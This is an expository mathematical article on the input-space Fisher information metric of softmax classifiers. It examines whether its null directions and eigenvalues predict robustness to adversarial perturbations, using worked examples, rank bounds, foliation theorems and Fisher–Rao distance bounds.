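# Do the null directions of the Fisher information metric in input space predict which perturbations cannot change a classifier's output?

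## The Fisher metric on a classifier's input space

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.8 for "cat" and 0.15 for "fox". The Fisher information metric is a standard way to measure how far apart two nearby probability distributions are. Applied to a classifier, it gives every small change to the input a length equal to the distance the output moves. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can change in 3,072 independent directions. One can choose these so that at least 3,063 have length zero. Directions of zero length are called null directions. If moving along them could never change the classifier's output, attackers could not use them to cause misclassifications.

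### Adversarial perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that imperceptible perturbations of this kind could switch a deep network's prediction on a test image almost at will. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea further back, to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The taxonomy also describes how researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke.

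Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny input changes can alter a classifier's output because neural networks behave linearly. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Shifting every value by 8/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although nobody would notice the change to any single pixel.

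The budget is the largest perturbation that an attacker may use, and it means little without the norm, the rule for measuring size. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one input value. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on inputs perturbed with a budget of 8/255, and used a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for one of their test attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 budget.

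### Logits, softmax and the logit margin

Before a neural network classifier outputs probabilities, its last layer computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁(x), …, z_C(x) for C classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same number. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities.

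The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Its lead over the runner-up is the logit margin, which is 1 in this example, and the prediction changes when the margin reaches zero. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) argued in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* that the error rate under attack grows as a power of the perturbation size, and that this growth depends only on the statistics of a network's logit differences.

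A perturbation can therefore change a classifier's output probabilities without changing the predicted class, but it cannot change the class without changing the probabilities. Wei and colleagues use the term "pseudo-attack" for a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss (the penalty that training minimises) but leaves the top class unchanged.

### Why only the second-order term survives

To measure a change in the output one needs a way to compare two distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

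KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over labels y drawn at random from p. This logarithm measures how strongly the label y supports p over q. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

Now let p be the classifier's output at x and q its output at x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation, and expand in powers of δ. The constant term is zero, since at δ = 0 the two distributions coincide. The first-order term is −Σᵢ pᵢ ∇log pᵢ · δ, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. Since pᵢ ∇log pᵢ is just ∇pᵢ, the sum is the gradient of p₁ + … + p_C. That total is 1 at every input, so its gradient is zero. Whatever probability one class gains, the others lose. (A quicker argument gives the same result: the divergence is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, so δ = 0 is a minimum, and a smooth function has no slope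 at its minimum.)

The second-order term involves −Σᵢ pᵢ ∇²log pᵢ. Differentiating the logarithm twice splits this into two pieces. One is −Σᵢ ∇²pᵢ, which vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1. The other piece remains:

KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀG(x)δ, with G(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ

The input Fisher matrix, G(x), has one row and one column per input value, so for CIFAR-10 it is 3,072 by 3,072. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) derived it in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* by treating the input as the unknown parameter of a statistical model. Some papers put the perturbed distribution first in the divergence, which makes no difference to second order.

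The formula also identifies the direction in which a small step changes the output most. An eigenvector of G is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so Gv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. A small step of Euclidean length ε along an eigenvector produces a divergence of about ½ε²λ. The divergence is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, so a step of length at most ε can produce a divergence of at most about ½ε²λ_max. A null direction is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero.

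Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the quadratic formula with measured divergences in eleven language models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the 99 ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi took small steps in the networks' internal activations rather than their inputs, but the same calculus applies to both.

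### Pulling the metric back through the network

For a softmax classifier the matrix has a more useful form. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a table with one row per class and one column per input value, whose entries are the rates at which each logit changes with each input. Taking the logarithm of softmax gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient is the i-th row of J minus the average row, where the average weights each class by its probability. Substituting this into the sum above gives

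G = JᵀBJ, with B = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nayebi and Ganguli derived this form of the Fisher matrix in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), and Martino and Tschiatschek use it in *FRInGe* (2026) to explain individual predictions.

In the product JᵀBJ, the J on the right converts an input step δ into a movement of the logits, and B measures the size of that movement as a change of distribution. Mathematicians call such a metric a pullback, meaning that it assigns to a step in one space the length of its image in another.

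δᵀGδ is the variance across classes of the rates at which the logits change along δ, with each class weighted by its probability. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so this variance is zero, and δ is a null direction, exactly when all the logits change at the same rate. This includes directions in which no logit changes and directions in which all the logits rise together, as from (2, 1, 0) towards (7, 6, 5).

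G is usually called "degenerate" or "singular" because it gives some non-zero steps zero length, whereas an ordinary Riemannian metric gives every non-zero step a positive length.

G is different from the parameter Fisher matrix, which is what "Fisher information" usually means in machine learning. The parameter matrix has the same formula, but its derivatives are with respect to the network's weights rather than the input. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) compare the two in *Model-centric Data Manifold* and call the input version the "local data matrix" to distinguish them. A null direction of the parameter matrix is a change to the weights that leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show how changing the image affects the output. Researchers also usually average the parameter matrix over a whole dataset, whereas G is computed at a single input, and its null directions vary from one input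 to the next. Grementieri and Fioresi omit the factor of ½ from the KL expansion, which doesn't affect the null directions but doubles every predicted divergence.

### Why the Fisher metric

Chentsov's theorem is the argument for measuring the output change with the Fisher metric rather than, for example, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. Suppose someone splits the class "cat" into "cat, coin shows heads" and "cat, coin shows tails", using a fair coin unrelated to the picture. The longer list of classes carries no new information about the input, so a sensible distance between outputs should not change. Suppose a two-class output of (0.5, 0.5) changes by (0.1, −0.1). The Fisher metric adds up the squared changes, each divided by its probability, and gives a squared length of 0.04. After the split, the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and the change is (0.05, 0.05,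 −0.1). The squared Fisher length is still 0.04, but the squared Euclidean length drops from 0.02 to 0.015. Chentsov proved that, apart from an overall scale factor, the Fisher metric is the only one that stays the same under every such split. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, notes that the original theorem covers only distributions over finitely many outcomes and reviews later extensions. The original is enough for a classifier with a finite list of classes.

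Despite its prominence in this literature, Chentsov's theorem settles only how to measure changes in the output. The Euclidean budget for input perturbations is a separate and fairly arbitrary choice. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 shrinks every eigenvalue of G by a factor of 65,025, and rescaling the pixels unequally can also change the direction of the top eigenvector. Null directions remain null under these changes of units, because a perturbation that leaves the output unchanged to first order does so whatever numbers describe it. They do not depend on Chentsov's theorem either. Any non-degenerate metric on the output distributions would pull back to a matrix with the same null directions, because those are the directions in which every class probability has zero derivative. The choice of the Fisher metric does affect the size of the nonzero eigenvalues.

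### A two-input example

Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes. The logit of class 1 is 2x₁ + x₂ and the logit of class 2 is always 0. This is logistic regression, the simplest probabilistic classifier. Write p for the probability of class 1. The Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and multiplying out JᵀBJ gives

G = p(1−p) × [4 2; 2 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. At the input (0.5, 0.386) the logit of class 1 is 1.386, so p = 0.8 and p(1−p) = 0.16. The matrix is then [0.64 0.32; 0.32 0.16]. It has one non-zero eigenvalue, 0.8, with eigenvector (2, 1), and one null direction, (1, −2).

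For a step of length 0.1 against the eigenvector, towards class 2, the formula predicts a divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0040. The true value is 0.0042. The approximation is less accurate for longer steps. A step of length 0.62 reduces the margin from 1.386 to zero, where both classes have probability 0.5 and the predicted class changes. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.154 for this step, which is a fifth below the true value of 0.193.

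Moving the input along the null direction adds t to x₁ and subtracts 2t from x₂. This changes the logit by 2t − 2t = 0 for every t, so the classifier's output stays at exactly 0.8 no matter how far the input moves.

### Three readings of the prediction

It is easy to overgeneralise from that straight line. "The classifier cannot be pushed along null directions" can mean at least three things, and authors often switch between them.

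On the infinitesimal reading, the output has zero rate of change along a null direction, which is true wherever the network is differentiable. If Gv = 0, the variance of the logit changes along v is zero, so all the logits change at the same rate and every probability has zero slope. This argument does not depend on training, architecture or data. Grementieri and Fioresi correctly qualify the claim with "up to a second order approximation" and call the null directions "noise directions".

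On the finite-step reading, the question is whether a perturbation of realistic size along a null direction also leaves the output unchanged. The answer depends on the network. In the logistic example, J is the same everywhere, so a direction that is null at one input is null at every input. In a deep network, J varies with the input, so a straight step that starts along a null direction may reach inputs where that direction is no longer null, and the output may change. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, avoid this problem by following a leaf, which is a connected surface of inputs that all receive the same output distribution. But a leaf can bend, and an attacker who adds a fixed perturbation to an image moves in a straight line, which may leave the leaf.

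Martino and Tschiatschek move an input step by step and use G to limit the length of each step, so that the output changes by no more than a set amount. This rule allows an enormous step in a nearly null direction, and the gradients they need can vary a good deal over such a distance, so they also cap the step's Euclidean length. Picozzi found a milder version of the problem in language models. Picozzi used the metric to predict how much less collateral change a geometry-aware edit to the activations would cause than a plain gradient edit. The measured advantage was 92% of the predicted one at the smallest of three edit sizes and 76% at the largest, which was ten times bigger.

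The safety reading makes the strongest claim, that the classifier is secure in its null directions and that small eigenvalues in general mean robustness. Zhao and colleagues hold that the larger an eigenvalue is, the more vulnerable the model is along its eigenvector. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this idea to score whole networks, based on the average of λ_max or of its reciprocal over a dataset. They also interpret the small G of a highly confident prediction as a sign of a "stable and robust region".

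This reading needs more than the finite-step one, because robustness concerns the predicted class under the worst perturbation an attacker can choose within the budget. In the logistic example, one of the two eigenvalues is zero, but a step of 0.62 along the other eigenvector still flips the class. With 3,063 null directions and nine others, the attacker would use the nine. A small λ_max doesn't guarantee robustness either, because it measures the output's sensitivity only at x, while the class changes where the margin reaches zero. Nayebi and Ganguli made a more careful claim in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They wrote that a flat map from input to output "likely confers robustness to gradient-based adversaries", which are attackers that follow the slope of the output. Such an attacker can get stuck where the output is flat, even when a misclassified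 input is nearby.

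## What is proved about null directions

The number of null directions follows from linear algebra alone for every softmax classifier, trained or not. It is harder to determine how far an input can move along them before the output changes, and the theorems about this depend on the kind of network.

### Counting the null directions

The rank of G is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, so a bound on the rank limits how many directions are not null. Since G = JᵀBJ, and a product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, the rank of G is at most the rank of B.

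Suppose B = diag(p) − ppᵀ sends some list of numbers u, one per class, to zero. For class i this means

pᵢ(uᵢ − Σₖ pₖuₖ) = 0

Softmax makes every pᵢ positive, so each uᵢ equals the weighted average Σₖ pₖuₖ, and all the entries of u are equal. Conversely, B sends every vector with equal entries to zero. The null space of B is therefore one-dimensional, so B has rank C − 1 for C classes, and G has rank at most C − 1. Tron and Fioresi (2024) prove this property of B in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*. They add that each class with a probability of exactly zero would lower the rank of B by one more. Softmax never produces an exact zero, although a very confident prediction has probabilities close to zero.

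A direction v is null exactly when all the logits change along it at the same rate, that is, when all the entries of Jv are equal. Such a direction may still change every logit. For example, a classifier with three inputs and logits x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃ and x₃ has an invertible Jacobian, so every nonzero step changes at least one logit. But increasing x₃ raises all three logits by the same amount, so (0, 0, 1) is a null direction of G.

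Grementieri and Fioresi describe the kernel as the directions orthogonal to all the gradients ∇log pᵢ. The transverse directions are the linear combinations of these gradients. There are C gradients, but their weighted sum Σᵢ pᵢ∇log pᵢ is zero, so at most C − 1 are independent, which gives the same bound.

The numbers below are for four standard image benchmarks. MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and ImageNet consists of photographs in 1,000 classes.

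| Benchmark | Input values | Classes | Non-null directions, at most | Null directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9 | 775 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 9 | 3,063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 99 | 2,973 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 999 | 149,529 |

Published bounds on the rank are sometimes one too high. Grementieri and Fioresi list 10, 100 and 1,000, although by their own proposition the rank is strictly less than the number of classes.

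The rank can also be much lower than C − 1. If one hidden layer has only five units, the logits depend on the input through five numbers, so G has rank at most 5. A network with random weights also has at least 775 null directions on MNIST, so a large kernel is not evidence that a network has learned to ignore noise.

### Where a null direction works at any distance

In a linear classifier the logits are z(x) = Wx + b, with a fixed matrix W. If v is a null direction, every entry of Wv equals the same number c, and moving by tv gives

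z(x + tv) = z(x) + tc(1, …, 1)

The shared constant cancels in the softmax, so the output stays the same for every t. Each set of inputs with the same output is an affine subspace.

Benfenati and Marta (2022) give a linear example in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, with three inputs and the two outputs x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃. Inputs that share both outputs lie on a straight line parallel to (8, 1, −5). If the two outputs were logits, the class probabilities would depend only on their difference, 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃, so inputs with the same probabilities would form a plane.

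Many image classifiers are piecewise linear because their hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat walls, or kinks, where some unit switches. J is constant inside a region, so the argument for linear classifiers applies, and the output stays exactly constant along a null direction until the path reaches a kink.

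One example is a network with two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ − 1). The logit of class 1 is the first unit plus twice the second, and the logit of class 2 is always 0. The kinks at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 divide the input plane into four regions.

| Region | Logit of class 1 | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 1 | x₁ | (0, 1) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, −1) |
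| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 1 | 2x₂ − 2 | (1, 0) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 1 | 0 | all |

At the input (0.5, 0.5), class 1 has a probability of 0.62. This probability stays exactly the same as x₂ increases to 1, where the second unit switches on. Increasing x₂ further raises the logit, so a path that keeps the output constant has to turn at (0.5, 1), go straight to (0, 1.25), then turn again and run left along the line x₂ = 1.25. The leaf through (0.5, 0.5) is therefore a chain of straight pieces. In the remaining region, where both units are off, the leaf is a quarter of the plane.

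### Leaves in smooth networks

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth function, such as the sigmoid or GeLU. J then generally varies continuously, and the null directions turn gradually from one input to the next. Where the rank of J is constant around an input, the constant rank theorem from multivariable calculus shows that the null directions are still tangent to smooth surfaces along which the output does not change.

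Suppose the Jacobian of the output probabilities has the same rank r at every input near x. The theorem then provides curved coordinates u₁, …, u_d for the inputs near x, and suitable coordinates for the outputs, in which the network becomes the map

(u₁, …, u_d) → (u₁, …, u_r, 0, …, 0)

The output depends only on the first r coordinates. Holding these fixed at their values for x and varying the other d − r gives a smooth surface of inputs with the same output, called the leaf through x. Its tangent directions are the null directions, along which every probability has zero slope. For an MNIST classifier whose G has rank 9, the leaf has 784 − 9 = 775 dimensions.

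The constant-rank assumption is necessary. If the logit of class 1 is x₁² + x₂² and that of class 2 is 0, the leaves are circles around the origin. At the origin, J is zero, so every direction is null. But no other input has the same output, so the null directions there do not join into a curve or surface. Trained networks can also have such singular points. Tron and colleagues trained a small network on the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found a singular point near (0.5, 0.5), and the leaves bend most sharply around it.

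Benfenati and Marta use a different method to prove that leaves exist. They call two inputs equivalent if a path of zero length connects them, measuring length with the pulled-back metric. By the definition of a pullback, a path through the input space is as long as its image among the outputs. Since any movement among the outputs has positive length, a path has zero length exactly when all the inputs on it have the same output. For smooth networks whose Jacobian has full rank everywhere, Benfenati and Marta prove that each class of equivalent inputs is a connected smooth surface tangent to the null directions, and is therefore a leaf.

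Two inputs can have the same output without being equivalent. Benfenati and Marta illustrate this with the Ackley function, a bumpy surface used to test optimisation methods. At one height, its contour consists of four separate curves, and each curve is a separate equivalence class. Similarly, a classifier may give two images identical probabilities even though no path along null directions connects them.

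The full-rank assumption can fail even when every weight matrix has full rank. Benfenati and Marta point out that randomly drawn weight matrices have full rank with probability one, which is enough if no layer is wider than the one before it. With a wider hidden layer, the Jacobian of the whole network can still lose rank at some inputs. In the third paper of the series, *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, Benfenati and Marta (2024) handle functions of this kind by removing the points where the gradient vanishes. They also extend the framework to convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, which need only continuous first derivatives. They give the dimension of an MNIST class as 774, or 784 minus 10, but it is at least 775 because the ten probabilities add up to 1.

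Nguiffo Boyom and Wolak (2018) give a more abstract condition in *Transversely Hessian foliations and information geometry*. It requires a connection, which is a rule for carrying vectors along paths, that preserves the degenerate Fisher metric and is torsion-free, a symmetry condition. Carrying a null vector along any path then produces another null vector, so the kernel has the same dimension everywhere, and its directions join into leaves that fill the space, forming a foliation. For classifiers this adds little to the constant rank theorem, because such a connection exists near every input around which the rank is constant.

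### Why transverse directions need not form surfaces

With more than two classes, the transverse directions may not join into surfaces that cross the leaves at right angles. If there are only two classes, each input has at most one transverse direction, and following it traces out a curve.

A classifier with three inputs and the logits x₁, x₂ + x₁x₃ and 0 shows how this can fail. At every input, the transverse directions are the combinations of X = (1, 0, 0) and Y = (0, 1, x₁). Start at the origin and take four steps of 0.1, first along X, then along Y, then back along X, then back along Y:

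(0, 0, 0) → (0.1, 0, 0) → (0.1, 0.1, 0.01) → (0, 0.1, 0.01) → (0, 0, 0.01)

Every step is transverse, but the path starts at the origin and ends 0.01 away from it along the third axis, which is the null direction at the origin. If a surface through the origin were tangent to the transverse directions, the path would stay on it. Paths with shorter steps end closer to the origin on the same axis, so the surface would contain a piece of the axis. This is impossible because the axis is at right angles to the surface at the origin.

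The Lie bracket [X, Y] measures the gap. It is the rate of change of Y along X minus the rate of change of X along Y, which equals (0, 0, 1) in this example. Suppose each point of a space has a set of allowed directions that varies smoothly and always has the same dimension. By Frobenius's theorem, these directions join into surfaces if and only if the bracket of any two allowed vector fields is also allowed.

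Null directions always pass this test. If V and W are null vector fields, every probability pᵢ has zero derivative along both. The derivative of pᵢ along [V, W] is V(W(pᵢ)) − W(V(pᵢ)). Both terms are zero, so the bracket is null too. In the example, the null direction is (0, −x₁, 1) and the leaves are straight lines.

There is no such argument for transverse directions. The bracket of two gradients ∇f and ∇g is H_g∇f − H_f∇g, where H_f and H_g are the matrices of second derivatives. If the logits are nonlinear functions of the input, this vector need not be a linear combination of the logits' gradients.

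Tron and Fioresi checked this numerically for networks trained on MNIST. They computed the dimension of the transverse space at 100 random inputs, before and after adding all the brackets. The dimension stayed at 9 with ReLU, but rose from 9 to 45 with the sigmoid and to an average of 44.84 with GeLU. Nine directions and the brackets of their 36 pairs can span at most 45 dimensions, so these smooth networks fail the test at or near the largest possible margin. Tron and colleagues nevertheless write of a transverse foliation for neural networks in general. That is justified for their XOR network, which has only one transverse direction at each regular point, and inside the regions of a ReLU network, but not for smooth networks with many classes.

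### Flat surfaces inside ReLU regions

Grementieri and Fioresi had already proved that ReLU networks pass the test. By their theorem, if a ReLU network has a softmax output and G has constant rank near an input x, then x lies on a surface whose tangent directions at every point are exactly the transverse directions. They call these surfaces leaves, although the output changes along them. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) uses the same term and defines a "data leaf" as a leaf that contains at least one point of the dataset.

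The published proof applies Frobenius's theorem. It expresses the brackets in terms of second derivatives. Away from the kinks, the second derivatives of the logits are zero, and the remaining terms are all multiples of the gradients ∇pₖ, so the brackets stay in the transverse space.

A much shorter argument starts from the fact that J is constant inside a linear region. The transverse directions are the linear combinations of the differences between J's rows, so they are the same at every input in the region, and the surfaces are parallel flat sheets. The rank is also constant, because the probabilities affect the size of the non-zero eigenvalues but not their number.

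Within a region, the eigenvalues of G can shrink towards zero without reaching it, so their sum, the trace, can fall while the rank stays the same. In the original paper, Grementieri and Fioresi saw the trace fall during training, took this as a sign that the rank might no longer be constant, and ran their experiments on a partly trained network.

### What happens at the kinks

A singular point is an input with other inputs of different rank arbitrarily close to it. Tron and Fioresi prove that in a ReLU network all singular points lie on the kinks, and that the kinks have zero total volume. The kernel of B is the same everywhere, so the rank of G can change only where J changes, and J changes only where the input to some hidden unit is exactly zero. Within any one region of the earlier layers, this condition is a linear equation whose solutions form a piece of a hyperplane, which has zero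 volume. The exception is a unit whose input is zero throughout a region, which would require its bias to have one exact value. Tron and Fioresi dismiss this case because it has probability zero after training.

A path can cross a kink even though the kinks have zero volume and a random input has no chance of lying exactly on one. In the two-unit network above, the kinks are two lines, and a path going up from (0.5, 0.5) meets one of them after a distance of 0.5.

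Across that kink, the transverse direction jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 2). In *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) study such crossings and prove that, for almost all weights, no set of smooth vector fields can span the transverse directions on both sides of every kink. They exclude only networks whose transverse directions are the same everywhere. To fix the problem, they set the transverse space to zero on the kinks by multiplying the gradients of the logits by a factor such as exp(−1/f²), where f is zero on the kink, so that the product goes smoothly to zero there. The modified directions satisfy the Stefan–Sussmann theorem, an extension of Frobenius's theorem to spaces of varying dimension, and therefore join into surfaces everywhere.

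The repair is mostly formal. On a kink, each "surface" is a single point, and a path that follows the modified vector fields never reaches a kink in finite time. The flat sheets inside the regions are unchanged, and sheets on opposite sides of a kink are not connected.

Equal-output leaves can cross kinks because the output of a ReLU network is continuous. Benfenati and Marta prove that for a single ReLU layer no class of equivalent inputs spans two regions, since some unit is positive in one and zero in the other. The result does not apply to the final output of a deeper network, where later layers can compensate when a unit switches on or off. In the two-unit network, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 1.1) lie on opposite sides of a kink, but both give class 1 a logit of 0.5, and the bent leaf connects them.

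### Curved leaves and straight steps

The theorems show that the output is constant along a leaf, but leaves usually curve. In the network with circular leaves, the null direction at (1, 0) is (0, 1). A straight step of length t in that direction moves off the circle to (1, t), where the logit is 1 + t² instead of 1. Leaves can be straight, as in the example with the logits x₁, x₂ + x₁x₃ and 0, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

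Even mapping a leaf is impractical. Benfenati and Marta consider building a grid of points on an MNIST class by stepping along all the null directions at once. By their count, ten rounds would produce 2⁷⁷⁴⁰ points, so they follow a random path instead. The path consists of short straight steps, which can cross a kink into a region with different null directions, so they check the metric for sudden jumps as they go.

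None of these results limits how sharply a leaf can bend. The constant rank theorem holds in some neighbourhood of x but doesn't give its size, which could be much smaller than the perturbations an attacker is allowed. In a ReLU network, the output along a null direction is exactly constant up to the first kink, but the theorems set no minimum distance to that kink.

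## What geodesics and curvature can and cannot say

Finding how far an input is from a change of class requires looking beyond a single point. Riemannian geometry has two standard tools for this, geodesics (shortest paths) and curvature. Geodesics give a sound guarantee if G is known all the way to the decision boundary. The usual curvature is the same for every network whose G has full rank, so it cannot distinguish a robust network from a fragile one.

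### The Fisher–Rao distance

The length of a path is the sum of the Fisher lengths of the small steps along it. The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them. A geodesic is a path that is the shortest route between any two of its points that are close together, like a great circle on a globe.

For C classes, the possible outputs are the lists of C positive numbers that add up to 1, which form the probability simplex. To find its geodesics, replace each probability pᵢ with zᵢ = 2√pᵢ. The squares of the new coordinates add up to 4, so every output lands on a sphere of radius 2, in the part where all coordinates are positive. A small change dpᵢ becomes dzᵢ = dpᵢ/√pᵢ, so

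Σᵢ dzᵢ² = Σᵢ dpᵢ²/pᵢ

The left side is the ordinary squared length on the sphere and the right side is the squared Fisher length, so the map preserves lengths. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues prove this in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (2023). Geodesics on the simplex therefore correspond to arcs of great circles. The angle between two outputs p and q, seen from the centre of the sphere, has cosine Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). Multiplying the angle by the radius gives the distance:

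d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

For a two-class prediction of (0.99, 0.01) and the tie (0.5, 0.5), the sum is √0.495 + √0.005 = 0.774, the angle is 0.685, and the Fisher–Rao distance is 1.37. The KL divergence is 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other. The Fisher–Rao distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly.

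With two classes, the outputs form a quarter of a circle of radius 2. This arc has length π and the tie is its midpoint, so no prediction is more than π/2 (about 1.57) from the tie. Raising the confidence from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the distance from 0.64 to 1.37, but raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.20.

The same limit holds for any number of classes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest probabilities. The outputs at which these two classes tie lie on a plane through the centre of the sphere, and trigonometry gives the distance to the nearest tie for first place as

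D = 2 arcsin((√p₁ − √p₂)/√2)

This is at most π/2. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.46.

With three or more classes, a geodesic between two distributions differs slightly from a path that mixes them in changing proportions. Halfway between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the mixture is (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), but the geodesic passes through (0.38, 0.28, 0.34). *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) derives π/(2√2), about 1.11, as the largest possible ratio between the lengths of the two paths. By a formula in *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026), the straight chord through the sphere is at most 2.6% shorter than the arc for distances up to π/2. The curvature of the simplex therefore hardly affects the distance from a prediction to the nearest tie.

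### A lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary

Suppose an attacker moves an input x in a straight line of Euclidean length r and reaches the decision boundary, where another class ties for first place. Meanwhile the output moves along a path of its own, whose Fisher length is at least D. At each point on the line, a small step of Euclidean length ds moves the output by at most √λ_max ds. If M is the largest value of √λ_max on the line, the output's path has length at most rM. So rM ≥ D, which gives

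r ≥ D/M

The attacker chooses the line, so a defender needs a value of M that holds in every direction. If √λ_max ≤ M everywhere within distance R of x, then no perturbation shorter than both R and D/M can change the predicted class.

For example, a logistic classifier with logits 2x₁ + x₂ and 0 gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 at the input (0.5, 0.386), so D = 0.64. On the way to the boundary, λ_max rises from 0.8 to 1.25, so M = 1.12 and the guaranteed distance is 0.58, compared with a true distance of 0.62. Using λ_max at the starting point instead would give 0.72, which is longer than the true distance. This error grows as predictions become more confident, because of saturation.

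The value of λ_max at the starting point does not by itself guarantee any distance to the boundary. Suppose a classifier has logits 10,000(x₁² + x₂²) and 1. At the origin, class 2 has probability 0.73 and G is zero, so D/√λ_max is infinite, but the boundary is 0.01 away. Increasing the factor of 10,000 brings the boundary arbitrarily close without changing the output or G at the origin. The correct bound still holds. Since √λ_max reaches 100 at the boundary and D is 0.48, the guaranteed distance is 0.0048.

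Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that λ_max at the input "bounds the worst-case perturbation impact". This is true only in the limit of very small perturbations. In an appendix they relate λ_max to a Lipschitz constant, the largest value of ‖J‖ in a ball around the input, where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J stretches a vector. Their inequality shows that a small Lipschitz constant implies a small λ_max. A guarantee would need the converse, which is false because λ_max can be small at one input while the Lipschitz constant is huge.

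Their upper bound on λ_max, the largest pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times ‖J‖², is also missing a factor of 2. If a classifier's two inputs are its two logits, then ‖J‖ = 1. When the classes are equally likely, the formula gives 0.25, but λ_max is 0.5. The corrected bound implies that λ_max is at most ½‖J‖².

If L is the largest ‖J‖ in the ball, the Fisher–Rao guarantee becomes √2·D/L. The logit margin m gives a simpler guarantee. The difference between two logits changes by at most √2·L per unit of distance, so the boundary is at least m/(√2·L) away. The margin guarantee is always at least as good as the Fisher–Rao one, because m is never smaller than 2D. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, m is 4.60 and 2D is 2.74. The Fisher–Rao distance can do better only if one bounds λ_max directly. That might help if a network's logits are steep only where its predictions are confident, since high confidence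 keeps λ_max small there.

Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, also measure outputs with the Fisher metric and derive conditions on the Jacobian that ensure robustness to perturbations of limited Euclidean norm. They constrain the network to be partially isometric around the training points. A partial isometry preserves lengths in the transverse directions, so every non-zero eigenvalue of G equals 1. If this held throughout a large enough ball, the guaranteed distance would be D. A ReLU network can achieve this only approximately, because J is constant inside each linear region while the probabilities change, and the eigenvalues change with them.

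### Why geodesics in the input space are not unique

Benfenati and Marta call the length of the shortest path between two inputs, measured with G, a pseudodistance because it can be zero for two different inputs. In the logistic example, every input on the decision boundary has the same pseudodistance, 0.64, from (0.5, 0.386), even if it is a thousand units away in Euclidean distance. Moving along null directions adds no length to a path, so infinitely many paths to the boundary tie for the shortest.

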